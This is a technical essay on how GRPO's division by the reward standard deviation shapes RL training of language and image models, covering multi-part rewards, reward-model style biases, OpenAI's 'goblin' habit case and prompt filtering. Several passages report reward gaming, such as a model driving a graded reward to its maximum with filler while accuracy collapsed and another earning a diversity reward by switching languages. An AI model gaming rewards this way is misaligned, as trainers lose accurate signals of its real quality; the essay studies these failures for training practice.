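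d/dp [2 arcsin(√p)] = 2 × 1/√(1 − p) × 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1 − p))

GRPO therefore raises the average of 2 arcsin(√p). This result appears in both *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025). Statisticians have long used this transform because the transformed sample proportion has roughly the same variance whatever the true proportion is.

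Raising a prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% increases the arcsine objective by 0.192, while raising it from 50% to 55% increases the objective by 0.100. Suppose an update would take one prompt from 5% to 10% and another from 50% to 43%. The average success rate would fall by one point, so mean-centering would push the model away from this update. GRPO would push the model toward it, because the arcsine objective would gain 0.192 from the first prompt and lose 0.140 from the second.

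In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this reweighting a "question-level difficulty bias" and propose Dr. GRPO to remove it. They point out that reinforcement learning usually normalizes advantages over a whole batch, whereas GRPO divides by a different number for each question, which gives questions different weights in the objective. The reweighting is a bias if the aim is the highest average success rate. But a trainer who would accept a slightly lower success rate on prompts of medium difficulty to make progress on hard ones may want some of this reweighting.

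Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform to the plain success rate, but they don't expect one choice to be best everywhere. With a single prompt, or with many prompts and a model flexible enough to solve them all, every increasing function of the success rate has its maximum at the same point. The choice matters when prompts compete, or when training stops before the model has mastered them.

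The arcsine is also an odd choice for someone who cares mainly about hard prompts, because it is symmetric, so raising the success rate from 90% to 95% counts as much as raising it from 5% to 10%. Thrampoulidis and colleagues analyze a one-sided alternative that multiplies GRPO's advantages by the group's failure rate. In large groups, this gives a prompt at 5% a coefficient 19 times that of a prompt at 95%, and the coefficient peaks at a success rate of 25%.

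How much the division shifts training depends on the prompts. Bay and Yearick computed the effect for Big-Math by adding up the prompts' large-group coefficients. Prompts with a success rate below 10% or above 90% made up 13.9% of the total without the division and 24.7% with it. For prompts with a success rate between 40% and 60%, the share of the total fell from 22.8% to 17.5%.

Those figures are for very large groups. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share of the extreme prompts rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. The simulation used 6,000 artificial prompts with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps, the hardest quarter of the prompts averaged a success rate of 99% with the division and 88% without it.

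This comparison probably overstates the benefit of dividing by s. Each artificial prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one could not harm another. The simulation also applied the sampled gradient directly, and since s is never more than 0.5, leaving out the division made every step at most half as large. Some of the 11-point gap may therefore reflect slower training. In language model training, Adam would largely cancel that difference in step size and leave mostly the change in the prompts' relative weights.

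### Comparisons on mathematics

The experiments that introduced Dr. GRPO don't show whether dividing by the spread of the rewards does harm, because Liu, Chen and colleagues removed a second division at the same time. That one divided by the length of each answer, which made the penalty per token smaller for long wrong answers. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on questions from MATH without either division, wrong answers became much shorter while accuracy held up, but removing the division by length is enough to explain that result.

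Hou also compared several versions of GRPO on GSM8K, running each for 80 steps with two random seeds. The average accuracy of the four variants ranged from 49.7% to 53.7%, and two seeds of the same variant differed by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%, compared with 52.6% for one seed of the standard method. This is weak evidence for Dr. GRPO, because its lead is no larger than the differences between seeds and it also changes how the software handles length.

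Two reports on larger training efforts compare dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by one computed across a batch of prompts, and not dividing. *Magistral* (2025), on Mistral AI's reasoning models, found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of answer length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found similar performance for all three and adopted the batch-wide version as marginally better. With a verifier and a varied set of mathematics problems, the division seems to matter little for average accuracy. The theory predicts gains on some prompts and losses on others, which these averages could hide.

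In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that the effect of dividing by the standard deviation depends on how spread out the rewards are. They trained base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 5,000 easy or 5,000 hard problems, with eight answers per prompt. On the easy problems, the models' answers soon became almost all alike, so the standard deviation of the rewards shrank, and removing the division made training more stable and the models more accurate. On the hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out and removing the division had little effect.

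In that test, though, both the mean and the standard deviation came from the whole batch. A batch-wide divisor is the same for every prompt, so it can't cause difficulty bias. The instability on easy problems must have come from the size of the steps, which grew as the divisor shrank. Adam adjusts to such a change only gradually. Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared divisors while always subtracting the group mean, and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation worked better than dividing by the group's.

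### When a program adds up several rewards

Dividing by the spread makes the largest difference on tasks where a program awards points for more than one thing. The total reward then reflects more than whether the answer is right or wrong, and the division also determines how much a minor component counts.

In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic operations to reach a target. An answer earned 0.1 for correct formatting and another 0.9 for a correct solution. Dividing by the spread of the rewards cut the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 85% to 60%, and the share of puzzles it solved on every one of 32 attempts fell from 66% to 36%. The accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model hardly changed, going from 84% to 86%. Park and colleagues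 discarded unstable runs in their main experiments, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

Their explanation starts with the early phase of training, when the smaller model solves no puzzles and its rewards are all 0 or 0.1. If half are 0 and half are 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.05, so dividing by it multiplies the advantages by 20. A formatting slip in this phase therefore counts as much as a wrong solution does later. In the run that divided by the standard deviation, answers became much longer and the reward stalled.

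To find the cause, Park and colleagues trained one model only on the positive normalized advantages and another only on the negative ones. The model trained on the negative ones also produced long answers, while the other behaved like the model trained without the division. They infer that the magnified penalties made every token in the penalized answers less likely, including the end-of-text token, so the model kept writing after giving its answer.

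In tool calling, where a model writes structured requests to outside software, dropping the division did the damage. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four answers per prompt for 100 steps. The reward was the sum of a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Averaged over five runs, the results on a standard benchmark were:

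| Method | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GRPO without the division | 0% | 29.26% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |

Without the division, the model learned the task almost as well but lost the format entirely. The different ranges of the two scores may be part of the reason. If four answers tie on correctness and two of them have the right format, their mean-centered advantages are ±0.5. If two answers score 3 for correctness and two score −3, with the format equal, the advantages are ±3. The division turns both into ±1. Dropping it gives groups that differ only in format a sixth of the weight of groups that differ only in correctness. Low weight explains slow learning but not a fall from 4.74% to zero, so training for correctness probably also pushed the model away from the format.

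The same explanation fits both experiments. Dividing by the spread gives a minor reward full weight whenever no other reward varies within the group. Magnifying the formatting points hurt in Countdown because they distracted from the puzzle, but for tool calls the format was half of what the trainers wanted.

GDPO, the method in the last row, normalizes each reward separately within the group, adds the results and then normalizes over the batch. Suppose a group has two answers, and each of two rewards is worth one point. If the first answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the pair the same advantages whether the second earns one point or both. GDPO gives advantages twice as large when the second earns both. Mean-centering also doubles them, but it leaves the rewards on their original scales, so a reward with a wide range still outweighs one with a narrow range.

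Liu, Dong and colleagues also tested GDPO on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO scored 29.4% on AIME, a set of competition problems, compared with 23.1% with GRPO, and exceeded the length limit less often. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the two methods tied on MATH, and GRPO was slightly ahead on two other benchmarks.

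Separate normalization doesn't fix a badly designed reward. Under both methods, models improved on the easy length reward first and lost accuracy early in training. Giving the length reward only for correct answers reduced this problem. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

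### Choosing a denominator

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is defensible when a reliable verifier gives right-or-wrong rewards and the trainer wants more weight on rare successes, though it adds the same extra weight to rare failures. Published comparisons on mathematics give little reason to expect it to change average accuracy much. The case for dividing is weaker when a program adds a small bonus to a large reward, because a group whose answers differ only in the bonus then gets as much weight as one whose answers differ in the large reward.

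Leaving out the division is the natural choice when the aim is to raise the average success rate, because mean-centering alone follows the gradient of that rate. The trainer then has to put the rewards on sensible scales by hand, or risk problems like those in the tool-calling runs.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the relative weights from mean-centering and puts them on a common scale. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe computing a single mean and standard deviation over a batch of 1,024 answers to 256 prompts. For mathematics, subtracting each group's mean and dividing by the batch-wide standard deviation is a reasonable default, given the results of Liu, Liu and colleagues and the similar choices in *Magistral* and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*.

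The batch-wide divisor still needs monitoring because it shrinks as uniform groups become common, which enlarges the advantages in the other groups. Suppose the software computes the divisor from the mean-centered advantages, and every group splits evenly between rewards of 0 and 1. The divisor is 0.5, and the advantages after division are ±1. If 90% of the groups later become uniform, the divisor falls to √(0.1 × 0.25), or 0.158, and the advantages in the remaining groups grow to ±3.2.

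A trainer can also keep GRPO's division but stop the denominator from becoming very small, for example by increasing the constant ε. Davis and Recht show that this moves the objective from the arcsine back toward the plain success rate. In groups of eight, a group with one success has a coefficient 66% as large as that of an evenly split group. Setting ε to 0.5 lowers this to 53%, about halfway to the 44% that mean-centering gives.

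Another way is a hard floor, which replaces any standard deviation below a set value with that value. With right-or-wrong rewards and groups of eight, a floor below 0.331 has no effect, because no mixed group has a smaller standard deviation. In Countdown, though, a floor of 0.3 would have shrunk the advantages in an evenly split formatting-only group from ±1 to about ±0.17, and left groups in which only some answers solved the puzzle unchanged. None of the experiments described here tested a floor, so the case for it rests on the formula. A floor is most useful with graded scores from a reward model, which can differ by far less than 0.1.

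## Small score differences and stylistic habits

A reward model can give slightly different scores to eight answers to a request for advice, even when they are about equally good. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so these small differences still produce a full-sized update. Whether the model picks up a habit this way, such as overusing a word or bold text, depends on what causes the differences.

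### Error in the scores

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, treat a graded reward as the sum of an answer's true quality and an error:

rᵢ = fᵢ + eᵢ

If the errors are unrelated to quality, the variances of the two parts add up. The standard deviation of a group's rewards is then about √(v² + τ²), where v is the spread of true quality in the group and τ is the typical size of the error. Dividing by it rescales quality and error alike. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and τ is 0.02:

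| Spread of true quality | Spread of rewards | Size of the error after division | Share of the advantages' variance due to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.201 | 0.10 | 1% |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.37 | 14% |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 100% |

The error contributes 0.02 in every row without the division, but with it the error counts nine times as much in a group whose quality varies by 0.01 as in one whose quality varies by 0.2. Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together.

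Weng and colleagues measured this kind of error for their checklist-based reward by scoring 16 answers to each of 100 prompts ten times. When language models did all the scoring, an answer's advantage changed sign between scorings 18.6% of the time. Adding programs that check explicit requirements, such as word counts, lowered this to 11.8%. They had selected prompts on which some answers met more of these requirements than others, so sign changes are probably more common among answers that nearly tie. These errors occur with or without the division, because dividing by a positive number can't change a sign. The division only affects how far the errors move the model.

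### Random error and consistent bias

The effects of a consistent bias accumulate over many prompts because it favors the same kind of answer each time, while random errors favor unrelated answers on different prompts and largely cancel.

Suppose all eight answers in every group are equally good, and four of them use bold text. The reward model's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02, and the reward model also adds 0.002 to any answer with bold text. After the division, the advantages of the bold answers are about 0.10 higher on average than those of the others. In a single group, random error typically creates a much larger gap, about 0.76 in one direction or the other. But averaging over N groups divides the random gap by √N and leaves the gap from the bias as it is:

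| Groups | Typical gap from random error | Gap from the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.0076 | 0.10 |

A run with 128 prompts per step gets through 10,000 groups in about 80 steps. By then the bias, which is too small to detect in any one group, is 13 times as large as the remaining random error.

Leaving out the division shrinks both gaps by a factor of about 50 but hardly changes their ratio, so mean-centering alone separates bias from noise no better in tied groups. It does give those groups less weight relative to groups with real differences in quality. If the spread of true quality is 0.2, the bonus of 0.002 becomes 0.01 after the division, a tenth of its value in the tied groups. The division therefore can't create a preference for bold text, but it amplifies an existing one most on prompts where the answers are otherwise equal.

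### Style biases in reward models

Reward models do have biases of this kind. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested three reward models on pairs of answers for which the better one was known. They split the pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of some stylistic feature than the worse one. Each cell gives the accuracy when the better answer had more of the feature, followed by the accuracy when it had less:

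| Feature | FsfairX (7B) | GRM (2B) | INF (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 95.1% / 77.9% | 89.9% / 89.3% | 96.7% / 95.7% |
| Paragraph breaks | 93.2% / 75.6% | 92.8% / 90.7% | 97.8% / 93.9% |
| Exclamation marks | 90.8% / 71.1% | 94.3% / 85.6% | 97.9% / 90.7% |

FsfairX does 17 points worse on pairs in which the better answer is shorter. GRM and INF do only slightly worse on these pairs, so most of FsfairX's gap must come from FsfairX itself, not from the pairs being harder to judge. All three models do worse when the better answer has fewer exclamation marks.

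One of their examples compares two answers to why leaves change color in autumn. A long answer with bold text attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone", and a short, plain answer explains it correctly. FsfairX scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. If these two answers formed a group, GRPO would give the false one an advantage of +1 and the true one −1, the same advantages they would get if a verifier had marked the false answer right and the true one wrong. With mean-centering alone, the advantages would be about ±0.008.

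Shinoda and colleagues also showed that these biases pass into trained models. FsfairX scored five answers to each prompt, and the researchers used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to favor the highest-scoring answer over the lowest. The trained model's answers were 20% longer than before. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty from FsfairX's scores, the answers became 4% shorter. DPO learns from pairs of answers and uses no group average or standard deviation, so a model can learn to write longer answers without GRPO. But choosing the highest and lowest scores discards the size of the gap between them, so this method shares GRPO's weakness with near-ties. A reward model's preference for answers that agree with the user could spread in the same way.

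### Secondary rewards when every answer is correct

Near-ties also arise when a trainer adds a small secondary reward to a verifier's score. Suppose all eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and the software subtracts 0.01 from four of them for exceeding a length limit. The mean is 0.995 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so dividing by the standard deviation gives the four short answers an advantage of +1 and the four long ones −1, the same as in a group where half the answers are wrong. If the trainer subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantages are ±0.005, a hundredth of the ±0.5 in a half-wrong group.

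A single wrong answer nearly removes the effect. If one answer is wrong, three are correct and short, and four are correct and long, the division gives the wrong answer −2.65, the short ones +0.40 and the long ones +0.36. Short and long answers then differ by about 0.03 instead of 2. The length penalty therefore has little effect on problems the model still sometimes gets wrong, but it determines the scores when every answer is correct. Groups with only correct answers become more common as training proceeds, so a fixed penalty has a growing effect. A trainer who mainly wants shorter answers may welcome this, but one who chose 0.01 because length mattered a hundredth as much as correctness gets a very different trade-off.

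The same arithmetic applies when a reward averages the opinions of several people. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. If 40 people answered a request, a title that one of them named earns 1/40 and a title that all of them named earns 1. When only one list in a group contains a rewarded title at a given rank, dividing by the spread gives that title the same advantage in either case. One run of a 3-billion-parameter model with averaged rewards and this division diverged, and its KL divergence from the reference model rose from 0.6 to 47. But with small rewards that controlled the length of the lists, a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally, and the division improved its results. Li, Jiang and colleagues therefore present the 40-fold amplification of the smaller reward as a worst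 case.

### Grading the reasoning in correct answers

A secondary reward can also grade the quality of the reasoning, which gives the model something to learn from groups in which every answer passed. *PAPO* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first tried using such a grade as the only reward. A language model scored each solution to a mathematics problem as 0, 0.5 or 1 by comparing it with a reference solution. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model being trained improved for 300 steps and reached 44.0% on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. Its answers then became much longer while its accuracy fell. After step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps, while the reward rose to its maximum. By the end, the answers were memorized filler unrelated to the question.

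Tan and colleagues think that the grading model sometimes gave credit to long wrong answers, and that the division then turned this credit into positive advantages. Their remedy, PAPO, adds two advantages. The first compares right and wrong answers across the whole group in the usual way. The second compares the reasoning grades of the correct answers only, so a wrong answer can't gain from a generous grade. The best accuracy on OlympiadBench was 51.3% with PAPO, compared with 46.3% with the verifier alone. When they computed the second advantage over the whole group, with wrong answers graded 0, accuracy reached 49.6%. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the grade and normalizing once gave only 46.7%.

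PAPO still divides by the spread in both comparisons. This doesn't magnify tiny differences, because different grades are at least 0.5 apart. But the quality comparison can still affect the total as much as correctness does. Suppose six of eight answers are correct, five with a grade of 1 and one with 0.5. The lower-graded answer gets +0.58 for being correct and −2.24 for its reasoning, which add up to −1.66. The two wrong answers get −1.73. Training therefore discourages a correct but slightly flawed solution almost as strongly as a wrong one. This is reasonable only if the grades are reliable. In a check on 332 correct answers, the grading model agreed with the majority of three human annotators 94.6% of the time.

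Tan and colleagues also replaced the grades in the second comparison with random numbers, which contain no information about quality. The model did worse than with the verifier alone and deteriorated late in training. Random error at full size is therefore harmful even though it favors no particular style. When they instead rewarded length among the correct answers, accuracy rose to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%. Rewarding length across the whole group reduced accuracy to 1.7%.

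PAPO also changed how the model writes. On problems that both models solved, the PAPO-trained model included an explicit verification step in 47.7% of its answers, compared with 22.7% for the model trained with the verifier alone. Accuracy also rose, so the model may be reasoning more carefully, but these percentages don't show which checks are useful and which merely look good to the grading model.

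### Language models trained without the division

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the division directly while developing DARLING, a method that rewards answers for being both good and different from the others in their group. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 prompts from real conversations, using a reward model for quality and eight answers per prompt. The first two columns below show how often a GPT-4o judge preferred the model's answers to a baseline's, the first with an adjustment for length. The last is the average number of answers with different meanings when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly:

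| Training | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, creative writing | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| DARLING with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Leaving out the division from ordinary GRPO improved all three measures. The gain in creative writing, from 61.1% to 68.1%, is less certain than it looks, because the error ranges overlap slightly and the same change lowered that score by 0.9 points in DARLING. GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers per prompt by 3.20, and leaving out the division restored only 0.20. Most of the loss must therefore have another cause, such as the ordinary effect of favoring whatever scores highest. Combining the reward for variety with mean-centering restored far more variety.

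In a further experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues rewarded variety, which they measured by counting four-word sequences that appeared in only one answer of the group. On mathematics problems, the model learned to earn this reward by writing in other languages or commenting on how hard the problem was. DARLING omits the division by default, so this habit probably didn't depend on it, and a consistent reward for unusual wording was apparently enough.

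Weng and colleagues compared standard GRPO with a fixed multiplier in a single diagnostic run of each. For the fixed multiplier, they subtracted the group mean and multiplied by 6, which is the same as dividing every group by about 0.17. The two methods performed alike early in training. Later, the fixed multiplier led to faster improvement and a higher peak on both the training reward and IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions. The timing fits the idea that near-ties do more harm as answers become more alike, but higher scores on these measures don't establish that the model's style was better.

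### Drifting styles in image generation

The problem is easy to see in image generators. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with two reward models that score one image at a time. Training with UnifiedReward raised the scores but made the images unnaturally dark. Training with HPSv2 made the images oversaturated, and their quality collapsed around step 160. HPSv2's scores were also closer together within each group. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to an "illusory advantage", a negligible difference in score that becomes large when divided by the group's standard deviation.

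Their remedy ranks the images in a group instead of scoring them separately. A model compares every pair, and each image's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. To test whether the ranking itself helped, they converted UnifiedReward's ordinary scores into win rates. This made the drift toward dark images much weaker, even though the scores came from the same reward model.

This result is hard to reconcile with magnified near-ties being the main cause. Eight images without exact ties always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1. This version keeps the division, so their advantages are always ±0.22, ±0.65, ±1.09 and ±1.53, whether the scores differed by 0.001 or by 1. Near-ties therefore still get full weight. Converting scores to win rates does remove the extra credit for being far ahead of the group, since a single outlier can reach 2.65 under ordinary GRPO but only 1.53 here.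 Extreme scores may therefore have contributed more to the drift than tiny gaps did.

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, tested the division itself on another image model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They rewarded it for rendering text legibly and measured other qualities that the reward ignored:

| Training | Legible text | Aesthetic score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 5.07 | 21.84 |
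| GRPO | 0.93 | 4.67 | 18.15 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.92 | 4.88 | 19.37 |
| GRPO without the division, with a KL penalty | 0.86 | 5.08 | 21.32 |

Removing the division recovered about half of the loss in aesthetic score and a third of the loss in diversity, with almost no loss of legibility. Adding a KL penalty recovered nearly all the rest but slowed progress on the text. He, Ye and colleagues conclude that removing the division helps but doesn't solve the problem by itself.

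Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping*, go further and shrink small score differences disproportionately. They raise the size of each mean-centered reward to a power greater than 1, keep its sign, and then divide by a standard deviation for the whole batch. With a power of 2, a reward one tenth as far from the mean gets one hundredth of the weight. On FLUX.1-dev, this method scored 0.67 on a test of prompt following, compared with 0.54 for a standard version of GRPO. The method depends on small differences being mostly noise and large ones mostly reflecting quality. If a reward model adds a large bonus for some style, the method strengthens that bonus too.

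### OpenAI's goblins

One well-documented verbal habit in a widely used language model is ChatGPT's frequent use of the words "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher asked the team investigating its verbal tics to include the two words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Most of these mentions were harmless metaphors, and the increase did not look alarming at the time.

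A larger increase came with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the words were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Nerdy was instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". By these figures, the word came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy responses as in others.

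OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, which shows that a preference can become a habit without holding in every dataset.

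The habit also spread beyond the rewarded personality. OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt contained the Nerdy instructions, but as mentions rose under those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. Spillover through shared parameters would produce this pattern. OpenAI also describes a second route, in which developers reuse a model's answers for later supervised training and the next model learns the habit from any answers that contain it. The supervised training data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. A wider search found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons used in the same way, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

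OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress these mentions.

OpenAI does not say how it computed advantages or how large the differences in reward were. The case therefore shows how a preference between answers to the same prompt can become a general habit, but not that normalization caused it. With mean-centering, a consistent bonus for goblins would also have accumulated, though more slowly on prompts where the answers were otherwise nearly equal. Comparing answers within a group also helps explain why such a habit can persist after training. Once every answer in a group contains the word, neither a bonus nor a penalty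 for it would affect the advantages.

### How to test whether the division causes tics

None of these experiments measures how often a particular word or formatting habit appears with and without the division. They measure win rates, variety or image quality, all of which can change for other reasons. One could test this directly by adding 0.01 to the reward of every answer that contains a chosen harmless word, then training the same model on the same prompts with and without the division. The version without it would need a fixed multiplier, as in the runs by Weng and colleagues, so that both versions take steps of similar size overall.

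Other runs would use no bonus, a bonus of 0.02, or a bonus of 0.01 for answers picked at random. The trainer would count the word in answers to new prompts, using several random seeds for each version. If the habit comes from magnifying small score differences, the word should spread faster with the division, and the gap between versions should be largest on prompts where the answers score almost the same. Without the division, doubling the bonus should roughly double the word's early growth, but with the division it should matter much less if the bonus is already larger than the other differences in score. If the word spreads equally fast in both versions, the reward model's bias is the problem and changing the formula won't help much.

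### Checks during training

The simplest check is to log each group's raw spread of rewards next to its advantages. If the best and worst answers differ by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 but get advantages of +1.5 and −1.5, someone should read them and judge whether one is better. Scoring a sample of answers several times gives an estimate of the random error in the scores. The model learns little about quality from groups whose spread is no larger than that error, so the error is a natural minimum for the denominator used to compute advantages.

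A trainer can find a consistent stylistic bias by changing only the style of an answer, such as by adding bold text or an exclamation mark, and comparing the scores before and after. Scoring the same answer repeatedly doesn't reveal the bias, because it is the same every time. An average difference of 0.005 over a few hundred restyled answers would be too small to notice in any one of them, but large enough to determine the advantages in a group whose scores otherwise tie.

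These edits only test for habits that someone has thought of, but a word count can find others. The trainer samples answers to a fixed set of prompts before training and at regular intervals during it, then lists the words and phrases whose frequency has grown most. If a word rises from 0.1% of answers to 0.275%, the same relative increase as OpenAI's 175%, about 27 of 10,000 sampled answers would contain it instead of 10. That increase is nearly three standard errors, but a search through 20,000 words would produce about 40 increases of that size by chance. For each word on the list, the trainer then compares the rewards of answers to the same prompt with and without the word, the same comparison that exposed the goblins. The sample should include prompts to which the suspected reward doesn't apply, and the trainer should repeat the count on any model-written answers before using them to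 train the next model.

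## Filtering prompts by difficulty and resampling

The choice of denominator affects only groups whose answers receive different rewards. To get more of these groups, a trainer can select prompts by success rate before training, replace groups with identical rewards as they appear, skip prompts that will probably produce them, or sample more answers to hard prompts.

### Filtering before training

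Xiong, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforce-Ada*, describe an offline filter for mathematics problems:

1. Sample 16 answers to each candidate problem from the model as it is before training.
2. Score the answers with a verifier.
3. Discard the problem if no answer is correct or if more than six are.

The run then starts with fewer uniform groups, with no extra computation per step. Removing very easy and very hard problems can also protect the model. Xiong and colleagues cite a Hugging Face finding that very easy problems can make a model worse, and a rare success on a very hard one may be a lucky guess.

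Filtering 100,000 candidate prompts before training requires generating 1.6 million answers, more than the 1.2 million that the basic GRPO run in *Reinforce-Ada* generates in 600 steps. This filtering is needed only once for each starting model.

The filter also loses useful problems, because a few samples give a poor estimate of the success rate. As a precedent, Xiong and colleagues cite the recipe for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models, which kept problems with two to five correct answers out of eight. The binomial formula gives the chance that each filter keeps a problem:

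| True success rate | Kept with 1–6 correct of 16 | Kept with 2–5 correct of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 56% | 6% |
| 10% | 81% | 19% |
| 25% | 91% | 63% |
| 50% | 23% | 82% |

The eight-answer filter removes almost every problem that the model solves 5% of the time. The 16-answer filter keeps more than half of those problems but discards most of the ones the model solves 50% of the time, even though a group of answers to such a problem is almost certain to include both correct and incorrect ones. A problem with no correct answers in 16 attempts isn't necessarily impossible for the model. In *Reinforce-Ada*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 26.5% of a set of problems on the first attempt, but 81.3% of them at least once in 256 attempts.

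An offline filter also measures difficulty only for the starting model. Some problems that are too hard at first would become useful halfway through the run, but they stay excluded unless the trainer repeats the filtering. If the model nearly always responds to some category of prompt in the same way, as it may to harmful requests, the filter can remove almost the whole category.

### Dynamic sampling

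*DAPO*, from March 2025, filters during training instead, so the selection changes with the model. Each step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of prompts and sample 16 answers to each.
2. Score the answers and discard every group in which all of them or none of them are correct.
3. Put the remaining groups in a buffer.
4. If the buffer holds fewer than 512 groups, draw more prompts and repeat.
5. Compute the advantages and update the model.

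If a share u of groups is uniform, the trainer has to draw 1/(1 − u) times as many prompts. That is 1.8 times as many at the 44% estimated for Big-Math with groups of eight, and ten times as many at 90%.

Adding dynamic sampling raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the 2024 AIME competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of the recipe's five additions to GRPO. Dynamic sampling was added last, and the gain might have been different without the other four already in place. *DAPO* also reports that the complete recipe, with half as many training steps, beat the score of 47 from an earlier DeepSeek model trained from the same base. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dynamic sampling, and the step count leaves out the extra answers generated in each step.

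According to *DAPO*, the extra answers did not significantly affect total training time, and in a test, a simpler baseline reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling than without it. This is because when the software waits for every answer before updating, a few very long answers determine how long generation takes. The hardware can generate extra answers during that time, but only if it has spare capacity.

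The overhead can be much larger than 1.8 times. In *Confucius3-Math*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) used dynamic sampling to train a 14-billion-parameter model for school mathematics and saw "up to 3 to 9 times more samples" generated for each batch. Uniform groups explain only part of this, because the software also threw away mixed groups once the batch was full.

Wu and colleagues saved surplus groups containing both good and bad answers for the next batch, even though the model had changed slightly by then. For the same amount of raw training data, this raised accuracy by up to three percentage points. It also gave better results after the same number of training steps, which reduced waste alone doesn't explain. They suggest that mixing answers from two slightly different versions of the model smooths training.

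Smaller experiments show less or no benefit from dynamic sampling. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the Countdown puzzle with eight answers per prompt. Accuracy peaked at around step 75, and after that dynamic sampling hindered further improvement compared with the same method without it. It also increased the computation time per step by more than 25%.

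Lian suggests that dynamic sampling removes a prompt's correct answers and leaves the inferior ones to compete with each other. But DAPO discards whole groups and never removes correct answers from a mixed group, so this can't be the reason if the software followed DAPO's procedure. Refilling may instead have kept the updates large late in the run, when many uniform groups in a batch would otherwise have made them smaller, but the experiment doesn't test this.

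Xiong and colleagues also compared DAPO with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. DAPO averaged 45.9% on four sets of mathematics problems. GRPO averaged 45.3% with four answers per prompt and 46.1% with eight, so at this scale doubling the group size helped at least as much as filtering.

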